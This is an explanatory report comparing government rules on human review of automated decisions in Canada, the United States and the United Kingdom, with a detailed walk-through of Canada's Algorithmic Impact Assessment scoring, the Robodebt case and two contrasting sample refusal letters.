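# Government Rules on Human Review of Automated Decisions in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

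## What are these rules, and what do they mean by human review?

Government departments use software to sort applications, estimate the chance of fraud and screen job candidates. Sometimes the software makes the decision, and sometimes it gives a score, summary or recommendation to an official, who decides. The national governments of Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom have each issued rules to their departments about such software. Canada has the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The United States has memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The United Kingdom has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The Canadian and US rules require some form of human review, at least for decisions with serious effects. The British standard requires departments to publish information about their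 tools and leaves human review to other law.

Canada acted first. Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board (the cabinet committee that manages federal spending and administration), launched the directive on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. *Doing Business In... 2026* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the first binding rules anywhere on government use of automated decisions. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), amendments in 2023 extended it to the government's internal services, so it now protects federal employees as well as the public. The latest amendments date from June 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make their older systems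 comply, according to Button, a Canadian firm that advises governments on software.

The UK government published its standard in November 2021 and at first only recommended it. It began making the standard mandatory for central government in 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* gives December 2024 as the date of the policy on which bodies and tools must comply. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says mandatory reporting began in 2025, probably because the requirement was applied some time after it was set.

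In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024, under President Biden. On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, OMB rescinded that memorandum and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its tone is more favorable to adopting AI, but it still requires agencies to apply safeguards to the uses with the most serious consequences, which it calls high-impact AI.

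### Instructions from the centre of government

All three instruments are orders from central government to its own departments. A person whose benefit or visa is at stake gains from them only if the department obeys. OMB states in a footnote that its memorandum governs agencies' own use of AI and "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone who loses a benefit because an agency skipped the required testing therefore has no claim under the memorandum itself. In Canada, the Treasury Board can penalise institutions and public servants for ignoring the directive, using whatever measures it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act.

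Statutes that give individuals rights work differently. One example is British data protection law, which applies alongside the ATRS. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that, since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most solely automated decisions about people, including ones with legal or similarly significant effects. Previously, they needed to fit one of three exceptions. But they must tell the person about the decision and let the person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These duties apply to banks as well as ministries, and the individual can invoke them.

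However, these safeguards in the statute apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. Canada's directive gives the individual no comparable entitlement, but it covers many more decisions, including those in which an official makes the final decision.

Instructions are also easier to change than statutes. OMB needed only its director's signature to replace the 2024 memorandum, while Canada's proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed before the 2025 election without passing Parliament. Officials can also make exceptions to instructions in individual cases. A Canadian department may ask an internal review board for an exception to the directive, and the chief AI officer of a US agency may waive a safeguard for a particular system.

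### What counts as an automated decision

Canada's definitions are the most detailed of the three. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit, admitting a traveller to Canada, approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into someone's conduct.

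An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. It may be as simple as a list of fixed rules or as complex as generative AI, as long as it does work that would otherwise call for judgment. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive does not cover spam filters, chatbots that point people to government websites, or software that turns away applicants under 18 when a regulation clearly sets that age. It does cover software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine has worked out, and chatbots that officers use to recommend a course of action.

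Under the Canadian directive, full automation means that the system makes the decision about a person on its own, and partial automation means that it contributes to the decision. The directive covers systems that make even modest contributions, such as a score, an intermediate finding early in a long process, or a summary of a client's file for the officer who will rule on eligibility. It therefore applies even when an officer signs the final decision.

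Such a broad scope makes sense because a rule that covered only full automation would have missed the system in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021. That system assessed families for risk but did not formally take the decisions. *When is a decision automated?* recounts that thousands of families nevertheless fell into debt and that the authorities took more than a thousand children from their homes.

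OMB's category of high-impact AI covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for what an agency decides or does, if the result significantly affects people's rights or safety. As in Canada, a system stays in the category even if a human oversees it. But a tool that contributes only minor information to a decision can fall outside the US safeguards, while the Canadian directive would still cover it. OMB also excludes software whose behaviour follows only from rules that humans wrote. This exclusion is large because such software does a good deal of benefits administration.

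Partial automation brings its own problem, automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. An officer who has sixty recommendations to review in a morning may agree with all of them, so that the software in practice makes most of the decisions officially made by a human. The British statute tries to deal with this through a standard of "meaningful" involvement, which a minister can define by regulation. *Unequal Uncertainty* notes criticism that the new framework is ambiguous and rewards token involvement. The incentive exists because an organisation no longer owes the individual the safeguards if it can show that a human took a meaningful part.

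### Three forms of human review

"Human review" can mean that a human makes the final decision, that a human can override the system, or that a human reconsiders the decision on appeal. These arrangements protect people to very different degrees.

Suppose a man applies for a housing benefit. The department's software compares his application with tax records, finds earnings above the limit and marks the claim for refusal. But the earnings belong to another man with the same name.

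If a human must make the final decision, the software's finding is only a recommendation, and the claim is not refused until an officer refuses it. The officer may open the tax record, see an address in a different city and approve the claim, and the applicant never learns that anything went wrong. Or the officer may trust the match and sign the refusal. Canada requires a human to make the final decision at the top two of its four impact levels, which are based on a scored assessment of each system. Of the three arrangements, this is the only one in which a person must act before any error can affect an applicant. It is expensive because an officer has to spend time on every claim.

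Now suppose that the software refuses the claim by itself and the letter goes out, but officials have the power to override it. That power helps the applicant only if an official looks at the case, and a quality-control team that checks one refusal in fifty will probably never see it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft and not the final wording, proposed a similar arrangement for systems at the lower two levels. They could decide without direct human involvement, provided that humans took part in quality assurance and could override the results.

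By the time of an appeal, the refusal has already taken effect. The applicant has to notice it, work out that the earnings are the problem, and ask for a human to look again. By then the rent may be overdue. OMB relies heavily on appeals. It requires agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI a "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, though only "when appropriate". In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations that the reviewer must be able to change the decision. Even with a good reviewer, appeals reveal only errors that somebody has a reason to complain about. If the software had wrongly approved the man's claim, he would have had little reason to appeal.

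A department can combine these arrangements, and the official terms make them easy to confuse. In Britain, the ICO uses "human intervention" only for a review that a person requests after a solely automated decision, and "human involvement" for the part people play while the decision is being made. Canada's 2023 text used "human intervention" for what the ICO calls human involvement.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of the harm that can follow when a government removes human checks. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for overpaid welfare by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and automatically raised a debt where the result did not match, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. This method fails for people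 with uneven earnings. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment. Australia had matched data in this way before, but Robodebt differed in its lack of human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports, and recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). By June 2026 the scheme had cost the government over A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). A royal commission found it "neither fair nor legal". The lack of human checks was only part of the problem. Averaging income in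 this way broke social security law, so an officer who applied the same formula would have raised the same debts. The people in charge also kept the scheme going for almost three years after it had come under heavy public criticism, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

The US memorandum probably would not apply to such a scheme, because dividing by 26 is a rule that humans wrote. The Canadian directive covers rule-based systems, but it exempts those that only automate calculations or carry out criteria set down in law. A department might argue that income averaging is just a calculation, but that argument should fail, since no law authorised the formula and it replaced an officer's judgment about whether a person owed money. The British standard would not have put an officer back in charge, but a public description of the method might have exposed the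 flaw sooner. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites Robodebt among its examples of opaque systems and argues that secrecy made many of these controversies worse.

The table compares the rules as they now stand, with M-25-21 as the US entry.

| | Canada: directive | United States: OMB memorandum | United Kingdom: ATRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | About 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency | Executive branch agencies; intelligence agencies need not apply the high-impact safeguards | Government departments, and arm's-length bodies that serve or deal directly with the public |
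| What triggers the duties | A system in live use that makes or helps make an administrative decision | AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | An algorithmic tool within the 2024 scope policy, chiefly one that influences decisions about the public |
| Must a human decide? | Yes, at the two highest impact levels | No, but agencies must ensure suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, offer human review and appeal | No |
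| What the affected person learns | That a system is in use, and why the decision came out as it did, in detail that depends on the impact level | No general duty to notify individuals among the minimum safeguards | Nothing individually; anyone can read the published record |
| What departments must publish | The results of the impact assessment and, above the lowest level, an expert review or a summary of it | A yearly inventory of AI uses, and summaries of any waivers | A record describing each tool |

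## How does Canada measure the risk of an automated decision?

Before a Canadian government department starts using an automated decision system covered by the directive, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines which safeguards apply, and only the top two levels require a human to make the final decision.

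### Which systems the directive covers

A system must meet five conditions, according to the Government of Canada's guide on scope:

- A federal department uses it.
- The department built or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly changed it since then.
- It plays some part in an administrative decision.
- It assists or replaces human judgment.
- It is in production, which means that it affects real clients.

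Most of the hard cases concern whether a system exercises judgment. Systems that summarize a client's file, estimate the probability of fraud in a transaction, or pick which job applicants get an interview are all covered. A system that applies an age limit fixed by regulation is not, nor is one that checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, which is clerical work. Software that sorts applications is covered if it works out the criteria itself, but not if legislation specifies them, such as province of residence. Fixed rules are covered if officials drew them from their own experience and discretion rather than just copying them from a statute.

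The directive applies to a pilot if its results contribute to decisions about even a few real clients, because the system is then in production. Tests on sample data are exempt.

The most important exclusion from the directive is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt because of the statute that created it. The agency assesses income tax and pays the main child benefit, so its decisions affect almost all Canadian households. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt because they are not legally a department, although the Department of National Defence is covered. The 2024 text also excluded officers who report to Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed including these officers.

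The directive does not cover systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them. Better analytical capabilities, a new group of clients or use for a different service would count as significant modifications. Security patches, a move to cloud hosting or retraining that leaves the model's capabilities much the same would not. The June 2026 deadline for older systems seems to apply only to systems that the directive already covered when the government amended it in 2025. A department can therefore keep using a crude system from 2015 without an assessment, but improving the system's analytical capabilities would bring it under the directive.

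A separate policy excludes national security systems from the directive. The government still tells departments that use these systems for administrative decisions to follow as much of the directive as they can without harming national security, and says some of these departments could publish an AIA.

### From answers to an impact level

The AIA is an online form. As of May 2026, it has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk questions cover what the system does and what harm it could cause, and the mitigation questions cover what the department is doing to limit that harm. Each scored answer has a fixed number of points. In an example from the Government of Canada's notes on the tool's code, "Yes" is worth 3 points and "No" is worth 0.

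The table shows how the points are divided. Its examples come from the question wording in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example of what a department must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | **65** | **169** | |
| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether the program attracts intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits |
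| System | 9 | 17 | Whether staff could do the work another way if the system failed |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether the method is a trade secret or hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Whether the decision concerns immigration, social assistance, licensing or another listed field |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | How serious the effects could be, how long they could last and whether they are reversible |
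| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether the system uses personal information, and whether its training data are biased |
| **Mitigation** | **41** | **77** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whether the department consulted the clients whom the system affects most |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | Whether clients can challenge the decision |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
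2. Add up the mitigation points and compare them with 80% of the maximum. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points.
3. If the department has at least 62 mitigation points, take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise leave it alone. The result is the current score.
4. Divide the current score by 169 to get a percentage. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

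Severe consequences for the people affected are not enough on their own to require a human decision. The data questions are worth slightly more than the questions about impact, and a system that scores all 60 points for the decision and its impact reaches only 36% of the total, which is Level II. Such a system would nearly always score more points elsewhere, for instance because it uses personal information.

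### A worked example

For example, a system that helps to assess disability benefit claims and has a raw impact score of 90 would be at Level III, because 90 is 53% of 169. An official would therefore have to make the final decision.

If the department has 62 mitigation points, it takes 15% off the 90, which leaves 76.5, or 45%. The system then drops to Level II and may decide claims without an official. With 61 points, the department gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. The department might gain the missing point by agreeing to publish its process for fixing poor data, which is one of the mitigation questions. Publishing that process would be good, but it is a strange reason to stop requiring an official to decide each claim.

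The deduction makes this difference for raw scores of about 87 to 99. It also moves scores of about 44 to 49 from Level II to Level I, and scores of about 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. These ranges are approximate because the bands are in whole percentages and the published method includes no rule for placing a score such as 50.4%.

This arithmetic assumes that the tool deducts 15% of the raw score, not 15 percentage points. The choice can change a system's level. For example, a raw score of 105 is 62% of the maximum. Deducting 15% of the score leaves 53%, which is still Level III, but deducting 15 percentage points leaves 47%, which is Level II. The official wording, "15% is deducted from the raw impact score", more naturally means 15% of the score, because the raw score is a number of points. A published assessment that received the deduction would show which reading is correct,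 but the ones discussed below did not receive it, since their raw and current scores are identical.

### What published assessments look like

In September 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) published an AIA for a tool that sorts work permit applications from people already in Canada and automatically finds some applicants eligible. IRCC (2023) gave the tool a raw impact score of 52, a mitigation score of 35 and a current score of 52, which put it at Level II. IRCC also said it might keep the tool's rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

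The questionnaire was shorter then. A 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. On those figures, IRCC's raw score was 41% of the maximum. Its mitigation score was 76%, two questionnaire points short of the threshold for a deduction, so its current score was the same as its raw score. The deduction would have lowered the score only to 35%, which is in the same impact level.

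A raw score means little by itself, as assessments of two employment insurance tools show. Both tools help staff decide which claims to recalculate. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one tool give a raw score of 30 and Level I, while its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the other give 27 and Level II. The lower score produced the higher level, probably because the department used versions of the questionnaire with different maximums. On the 2024 scale, 27 points would be 21%, which is Level I. To compare two published scores, a reader has to know which version each department used.

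In a reply to a parliamentary question, IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) lists seven published assessments, all at Level II. They include assessments of tools for visitor visas, privately sponsored refugees, and the spouses and partners of people in Canada. The directive describes Level II decisions as likely to have moderate, short-term effects that are probably reversible, which is a mild description of a decision about whether a couple may live together. IRCC could reply that several of the tools only sort applications, or only approve them, and leave any refusal to an officer. This is a fair point about the work permit tool, but a weaker one about a sorting tool whose label might influence the officer who reads the file next. The seven results show that a department can automate parts of many important decisions without reaching Level III, though they do not prove that IRCC scored its tools too low.

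### Departments choose their own answers

The department that wants to use the system also fills in the questionnaire. Some of the answers are facts, such as whether the system uses personal information, but many are opinions. In seven questions in the 2025 wording, the department rates the system's impact on matters such as people's rights, health and economic interests as "little to no", "moderate", "high" or "very high". The questions do not define where "moderate" ends and "high" begins, although departments must explain their choice. Two honest teams could easily disagree on several of these ratings, which could change the system's impact level if its score is near a boundary between levels.

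The Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, also displays the score and the level, and the government invites departments to use it as many times as they need, so a team can see how its answers affect the result. This helps a team design a safer system, but it would equally help a team find out which answers to soften to get a lower score.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. The rule is harder to defend for risk questions, where it makes a system look safer the less the department knows about it.

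If a department buys résumé-screening software and the vendor will not describe the training data, the department cannot tell whether the data are biased against older applicants. Under the general rule, it should choose the answer with the fewest points, the same answer it would choose if it had checked the data and found no bias. The 2025 wording offers "Unsure" as an answer to this question and requires an explanation, but the published method does not list the points for that answer. Giving unknown answers the highest risk score would be better, because the department would then have a reason to press the vendor for information.

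Departments must complete the AIA twice, once at the start of design and again before the system goes into production. They publish the results of the second round, which should remove many of the unknowns. The mitigation questions cover plans in the first round and existing measures in the second. For example, a department first reports whether it will test its data for bias, and later whether it has a process for doing so.

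Most mitigation questions are about whether a safeguard exists, not how good it is, so a superficial bias test can earn the same "Yes" as a thorough one. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people who had to apply it were looking for an acceptable standard to meet, but nobody had developed one, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Departments also earn some of the points for things they must do anyway. The mitigation questions cover telling clients how they can challenge a decision, consulting the department's lawyers and developing processes to test for bias, all of which the directive requires whatever the system's level. Departments can also earn points for logging the cases in which officials override the system and for training on automation bias. Both measures are meant to improve human review, but the points for them can help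 a department reach the threshold at which it no longer needs a human to make the decision.

### How consistently do people complete the assessment?

There is little direct evidence on whether different teams would assign the same system the same level. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) reports an experiment that came fairly close to testing this. In March 2023, 38 university students worked in teams of three or four to assess an imaginary AI product in a single 80-minute class. They played the parts of a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of users. Each team completed one of three forms, from Canada's Treasury Board, the US Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. The Canadian form was version 0.10.0, the version IRCC used for its work permit tool.

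The researchers collected the students' opinions of the forms but did not compare the scores that different teams gave the same product. Several students who used the Canadian form could not understand how it turned answers into points, or found the scores hard to interpret. One wanted to go back through a finished draft to see which other choices would have lowered the score. Another noticed that the mitigation questions accepted any in-house procedure, whatever it contained. Two students who used Microsoft's form said the result depended heavily on who filled it in. Canada's form has more multiple-choice questions, which should reduce the variation, but its users still have to judge how serious an impact is.

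The Canadian form also worked badly for general-purpose AI. Half of the teams assessed a video chatbot that users could adapt to any purpose, and students on these teams who used the Canadian form were especially likely to complain that parts of it did not fit. The exercise partly caused this problem, because the directive applies to a particular use in a particular decision. But departments increasingly buy general-purpose models, and a department that uses one model both to summarise benefit files and to rank job applicants has to consider the risks of each use separately.

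These were students working from a one-paragraph description of a fictional product, and public servants know far more about their own programs. Still, the officials who run the AIA have seen similar variation in real assessments. Benoit Deshaies, then the Treasury Board's director of responsible data and AI, acknowledged to the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, that not all AIAs are equally good. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports his view that quality had improved since 2019 and that assessments tended to be more robust when departments chose to work with his team. IT staff completed many of the early assessments on their own. Deshaies and his colleague Dawn Hall thought the results were better when lawyers and program experts took part.

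Their account is impressionistic, but they have read many of these assessments, and it suggests that who fills in the form affects the quality of the answers. It does not show how often this changes the level. The Treasury Board has since written a guide for departments, partly to improve "the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses", according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page.

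### The case for self-assessment

Letting departments assess themselves makes sense because they know their programs, clients and data, and an outside assessor would have to get most of that information from them. Departments can also start early. A team that completes the questionnaire at the design stage can still drop a doubtful source of data or add a way to appeal. Such changes are harder to make if an auditor arrives just before launch, when most of the money has been spent.

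Completing the form may also change people's views. In Johnson and Heidari's study, half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. They also held machine learning experts more responsible for dealing with the problems, and this increase was largest among those who used the Canadian form. The study included no significance tests and the changes were small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

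Hall told Kaye that a numerical score links the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. It also lets every department use the same formula to work out its obligations in advance, without negotiating them. Kaye worries that people may read more into such scores than the scores justify. The worked example above supports this, because the difference between 61 and 62 mitigation points is far smaller than the uncertainty in the answers that produce them.

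Outsiders have some chance to check the answers, because departments must publish the final results and may have to produce supporting documents. Kaye describes how Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, learned from a document published with one of IRCC's assessments that travel history and country of origin affected how a tool categorised applicants. The 2024 review proposed that a senior official approve each AIA before publication and send the Treasury Board a signed summary of compliance before the system goes live.

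The most thorough check is peer review, in which experts examine the system before launch. A draft of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on peer review* (2024) includes the AIA and its supporting documents in the review, so a reviewer could challenge an answer that looks too low. But the directive requires peer review only for systems at Level II or above, so if a department underestimates a system's risks enough to place it at Level I, no outside expert has to check the score.

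These arguments support having departments complete the questionnaire more strongly than they support letting the answers set the level unchecked. The Treasury Board could keep self-assessment but have someone else verify the answers whenever a score falls near a boundary or depends on the 15% deduction. It could also occasionally have two teams score the same system independently to see how much the level depends on who fills in the form.

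## When must a human decide in Canada, and what must people be told?

At Canada's two highest impact levels, III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the department must define earlier points in the process where humans take part. The level also determines what the department tells people, whether outside experts examine the system, how much training staff receive and who approves the launch.

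The table gives the requirements in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text and, in the last column, the changes the Government of Canada proposed in November 2024. The June 2025 amendments adopted at least some of these changes, but the wording now in force may differ from the proposals.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Change proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
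| Who decides | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision, with defined points of human involvement before it | Same as Level III | Levels I and II: people help with quality assurance and can override the system. Levels III and IV: people review its output and can override it |
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | Same as Level III | Notice at every level |
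| Explanation | A published general account of common results | Reasons given to the client with any refusal or regulatory action, plus the general account | Same as Level II | Same as Level II | Refused clients also learn how officers used the system's output |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts | The review also covers the AIA |
| Training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | Training at every level, recurring at Levels III and IV |
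| Approval to launch | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board | An assistant deputy minister approves at Levels I and II |

### What each level means in practice

At Level I, a department has few duties towards the individual. The Government of Canada assessment of the employment insurance tool at this level lists no peer review or notice and allows decisions without direct human involvement. The department must still test for bias, get legal advice and provide information on recourse, as the directive requires for every system. It must also monitor the results after launch and publish information on how well the system works.

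A Level II system can still refuse a claim by itself, but the department must warn people that it uses automation and give reasons to anyone it refuses. It must also consult an expert and complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how the system could affect different groups of people. All seven assessments on IRCC's 2023 list are Level II. IRCC may choose to have an officer make the final decision, but the directive does not require it.

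Another Level II assessment, from Public Services and Procurement Canada, shows that the tool deducts 15% of the raw score, not 15 percentage points. The raw score is 54 and the current score is 46, which is 54 less 15% (45.9), rounded.

The largest change comes at Level III. The 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision and also requires specific points of human intervention during the process, so a department cannot comply just by adding a signature at the end. In a disability claim, for example, one officer might check that the system has read the medical report correctly before it produces a recommendation, and another might then decide the claim. The department also needs a plan for continuing the service if the system fails.

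The rule covers approvals as well as refusals. Even if a Level III system could reliably identify claims that plainly qualify, an officer would still have to approve each one, and claimants would wait longer for undisputed payments. Requiring a human only for refusals would cost less and would put officers where errors are most likely to hurt claimants. But it would be a poor rule for approving drugs or admitting travellers, where a mistaken approval can hurt other people, and the directive uses one rule for all of these decisions.

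Level IV adds scrutiny of the system but not of the individual decision. Ministers on the Treasury Board must approve the launch, and at least two experts must review the system. A single official can still make the final decision, even though the directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible effects. Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 draft requires a second official to confirm the most serious refusals, although such a requirement would fit the logic of the four levels.

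### The amendments from 2019 to 2025

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has reviewed the directive four times since 2019. According to the Secretariat, the first review, in 2020–21, strengthened the rules on transparency and quality assurance, and the second, in 2021–22, produced guidelines. The 2021 version (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021) required departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) before launching a system and to release the results, but did not require them to release the results by then. The public might therefore not learn of a system's risks until after it had started to affect people.

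*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed the timing of the algorithmic impact assessment's release among the directive's weaknesses, along with explanation, peer review and contingency planning. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also told departments during the consultation that the directive had no criteria for a meaningful explanation. Without criteria, departments could present almost any explanation as meaningful.

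The resulting amendments took effect on 25 April 2023. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), they required departments to publish both the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and the peer review findings before launching a system. They also strengthened the rules on bias testing, data governance and explanation. New systems had six months to comply and existing systems had a year.

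From 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025, the Secretariat consulted on draft changes for the fourth review. Three of the changes would have made human review more substantial. Departments would record every human override, along with complaints and unexpected impacts, and use the records to correct the system. People would be able to override systems at Levels I and II. When a department refused a claim at Level II or above, it would have to tell the client how officers had used the system's output.

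The consultation also raised the possibility of banning some uses, however much human review a department provided. Examples included scoring people on their social behaviour and using AI to infer emotions to judge someone's risk or skills. The Secretariat planned to put these bans in a different directive, on service and digital matters, and was still asking for advice on how to approach them.

Later guidance confirms part of what the government adopted in June 2025. On its AIA page, dated May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to "review, approve and update" their assessments. The 2023 text required them to review and update, and the 2024 draft added approval. The page also refers to a second subsection on reporting. In the draft, that subsection contained the duty to send the Secretariat a compliance summary, so the government probably adopted this proposal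 too.

The evidence that the government adopted the proposed rule on recording overrides is weaker. The peer review rule was subsection 6.3.5 in the 2023 text. The draft put the override rule before it, making peer review 6.3.6, and the current guide on peer review cites it as 6.3.7. The government seems to have added two subsections before peer review, and one of them could well be the override rule. But the government could also have changed the proposed wording or added something else.

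There is no comparable sign that the government adopted the power to override at lower levels or the duty to explain how officers used the output. The AIA page and the guides on scope and peer review mention neither, so both are best treated as proposals.

The deadline of 24 June 2026 for existing systems also rests on secondary accounts. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, gives the same date as Button and says it applies to systems that departments developed or bought before 24 June 2025. Etemad runs a company that sells a compliance framework, and he makes some mistakes about the directive, such as counting 48 questions in the AIA when it has 106. The Secretariat's AIA page does not mention a deadline, although the page is dated less than a month before the deadline Etemad gives. The date is still plausible, because the government updated its guide on scope exactly a year earlier, on 24 June 2025,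 and in 2023 it also gave existing systems a year to comply.

### Two explanations of the same refusal

The directive requires a department to publish a general explanation of its automated system. From Level II, the department must also give a client individual reasons when it refuses a benefit or service or takes regulatory action. Under the Government of Canada draft, the general explanation covers the system's role, the data it uses and their sources, its criteria, its output, and the results of any reviews or audits. The individual reasons cover the main factors behind the system's output, such as the scores or weights, and how officers used that output.

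Suppose that Anne Roy claims an income supplement for people who earn no more than $30,000 a year. A Level III system compares her claim with employers' records, finds wages that she did not declare and recommends refusal. An officer agrees. The department could send her this letter:

> Thank you for your claim for the income supplement. We used an automated system and all the information available to us to assess your eligibility. Unfortunately, you do not meet the criteria at this time. A qualified officer makes every final decision. You can read about our use of automated systems on our website, and you may have the right to ask for a review.

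Or it could send her this one:

> We have refused your claim for the income supplement because our records show that you earned $34,200 in 2025. The limit is $30,000. You declared $22,700. An automated system compared your claim with the records that employers send us and found another $11,500 from Northway Foods. It recommended refusal because the total is above the limit. It did not consider anything else. An officer checked that the name and date of birth in the employer's record match yours, but did not contact the employer. The officer then decided to refuse your claim. If you did not earn this money, or if the amount is wrong, you have until 30 April 2026 to ask us to reconsider. Another officer will look at your claim. Please send any pay slips you have, or tell us if you never worked for Northway Foods. The page on income checks on our website describes how the system works.

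The first letter does not meet the standard, though every sentence in it may be true. It mentions the criteria without naming the one that Roy failed, and it gives her no facts about her own case. It says that the department used a system but not what the system found. The sentence about a qualified officer describes the department's general practice, so Roy cannot tell what the officer did with her claim. The letter also does not tell her whether she can ask for a review. If she has never worked for Northway Foods, she has no way to discover that this is the problem.

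The second letter gives her the reason, the figures, where they came from and what the officer did. She can see at once whether the $11,500 is hers and what to send if it is not. These details make the letter adequate, not its extra length. Adding two paragraphs about the department's commitment to responsible AI would not have improved the first letter.

The paragraph about the officer is central to the 2024 proposal. It is slightly embarrassing for the department because it shows that nobody telephoned Northway Foods. But if the department has to tell the person it refused what the officer did, it has a reason to make sure the officer does the work.

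Income matching is easy to explain because the system applies one rule to two numbers. A fraud model that combines two hundred pieces of information is harder to explain. Telling Roy that she scored 82 out of 100 would not help her, so the department would have to work out which facts raised her score the most. It might also worry that detailed explanations would teach dishonest applicants how to avoid detection. IRCC may keep its work permit rules secret for a similar reason. The department could tell Roy which facts counted against her without publishing every weight in the model. The draft does not explain how to balance applicants' interest in an explanation against the department's interest in detecting fraud.

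Generative AI creates a different problem. If a system summarises Roy's file and leaves out a letter from her employer, the officer may refuse the claim for a reason that looks sound, and neither of them can see that the missing letter was the main factor. A useful explanation would at least tell Roy whether the officer read the file itself or only the summary.

Some people harmed by a system will never receive an individual explanation. If a sorting tool puts Roy's claim in a slow queue, she may wait for months without an explanation, because the department has not refused her anything. Under the directive, a person refused by a Level I system gets only the published general explanation. Other law may help, since the directive's duty to explain applies "in addition to any applicable legal requirement". Canadian law requires fairer procedures when a decision matters more to the person.

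The directive also does not create a right of appeal if a program has none. The 2023 text requires departments to provide clients with any recourse options that are available. The 2024 draft would have required those options to be timely, effective and easy to use. Roy's second letter can offer her another officer only because the imaginary program has a reconsideration process.

### How peer review works

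Peer review is meant to find faults in an automated decision system before it affects anyone, while explanations help a person find an error in an individual decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out the peer review process.

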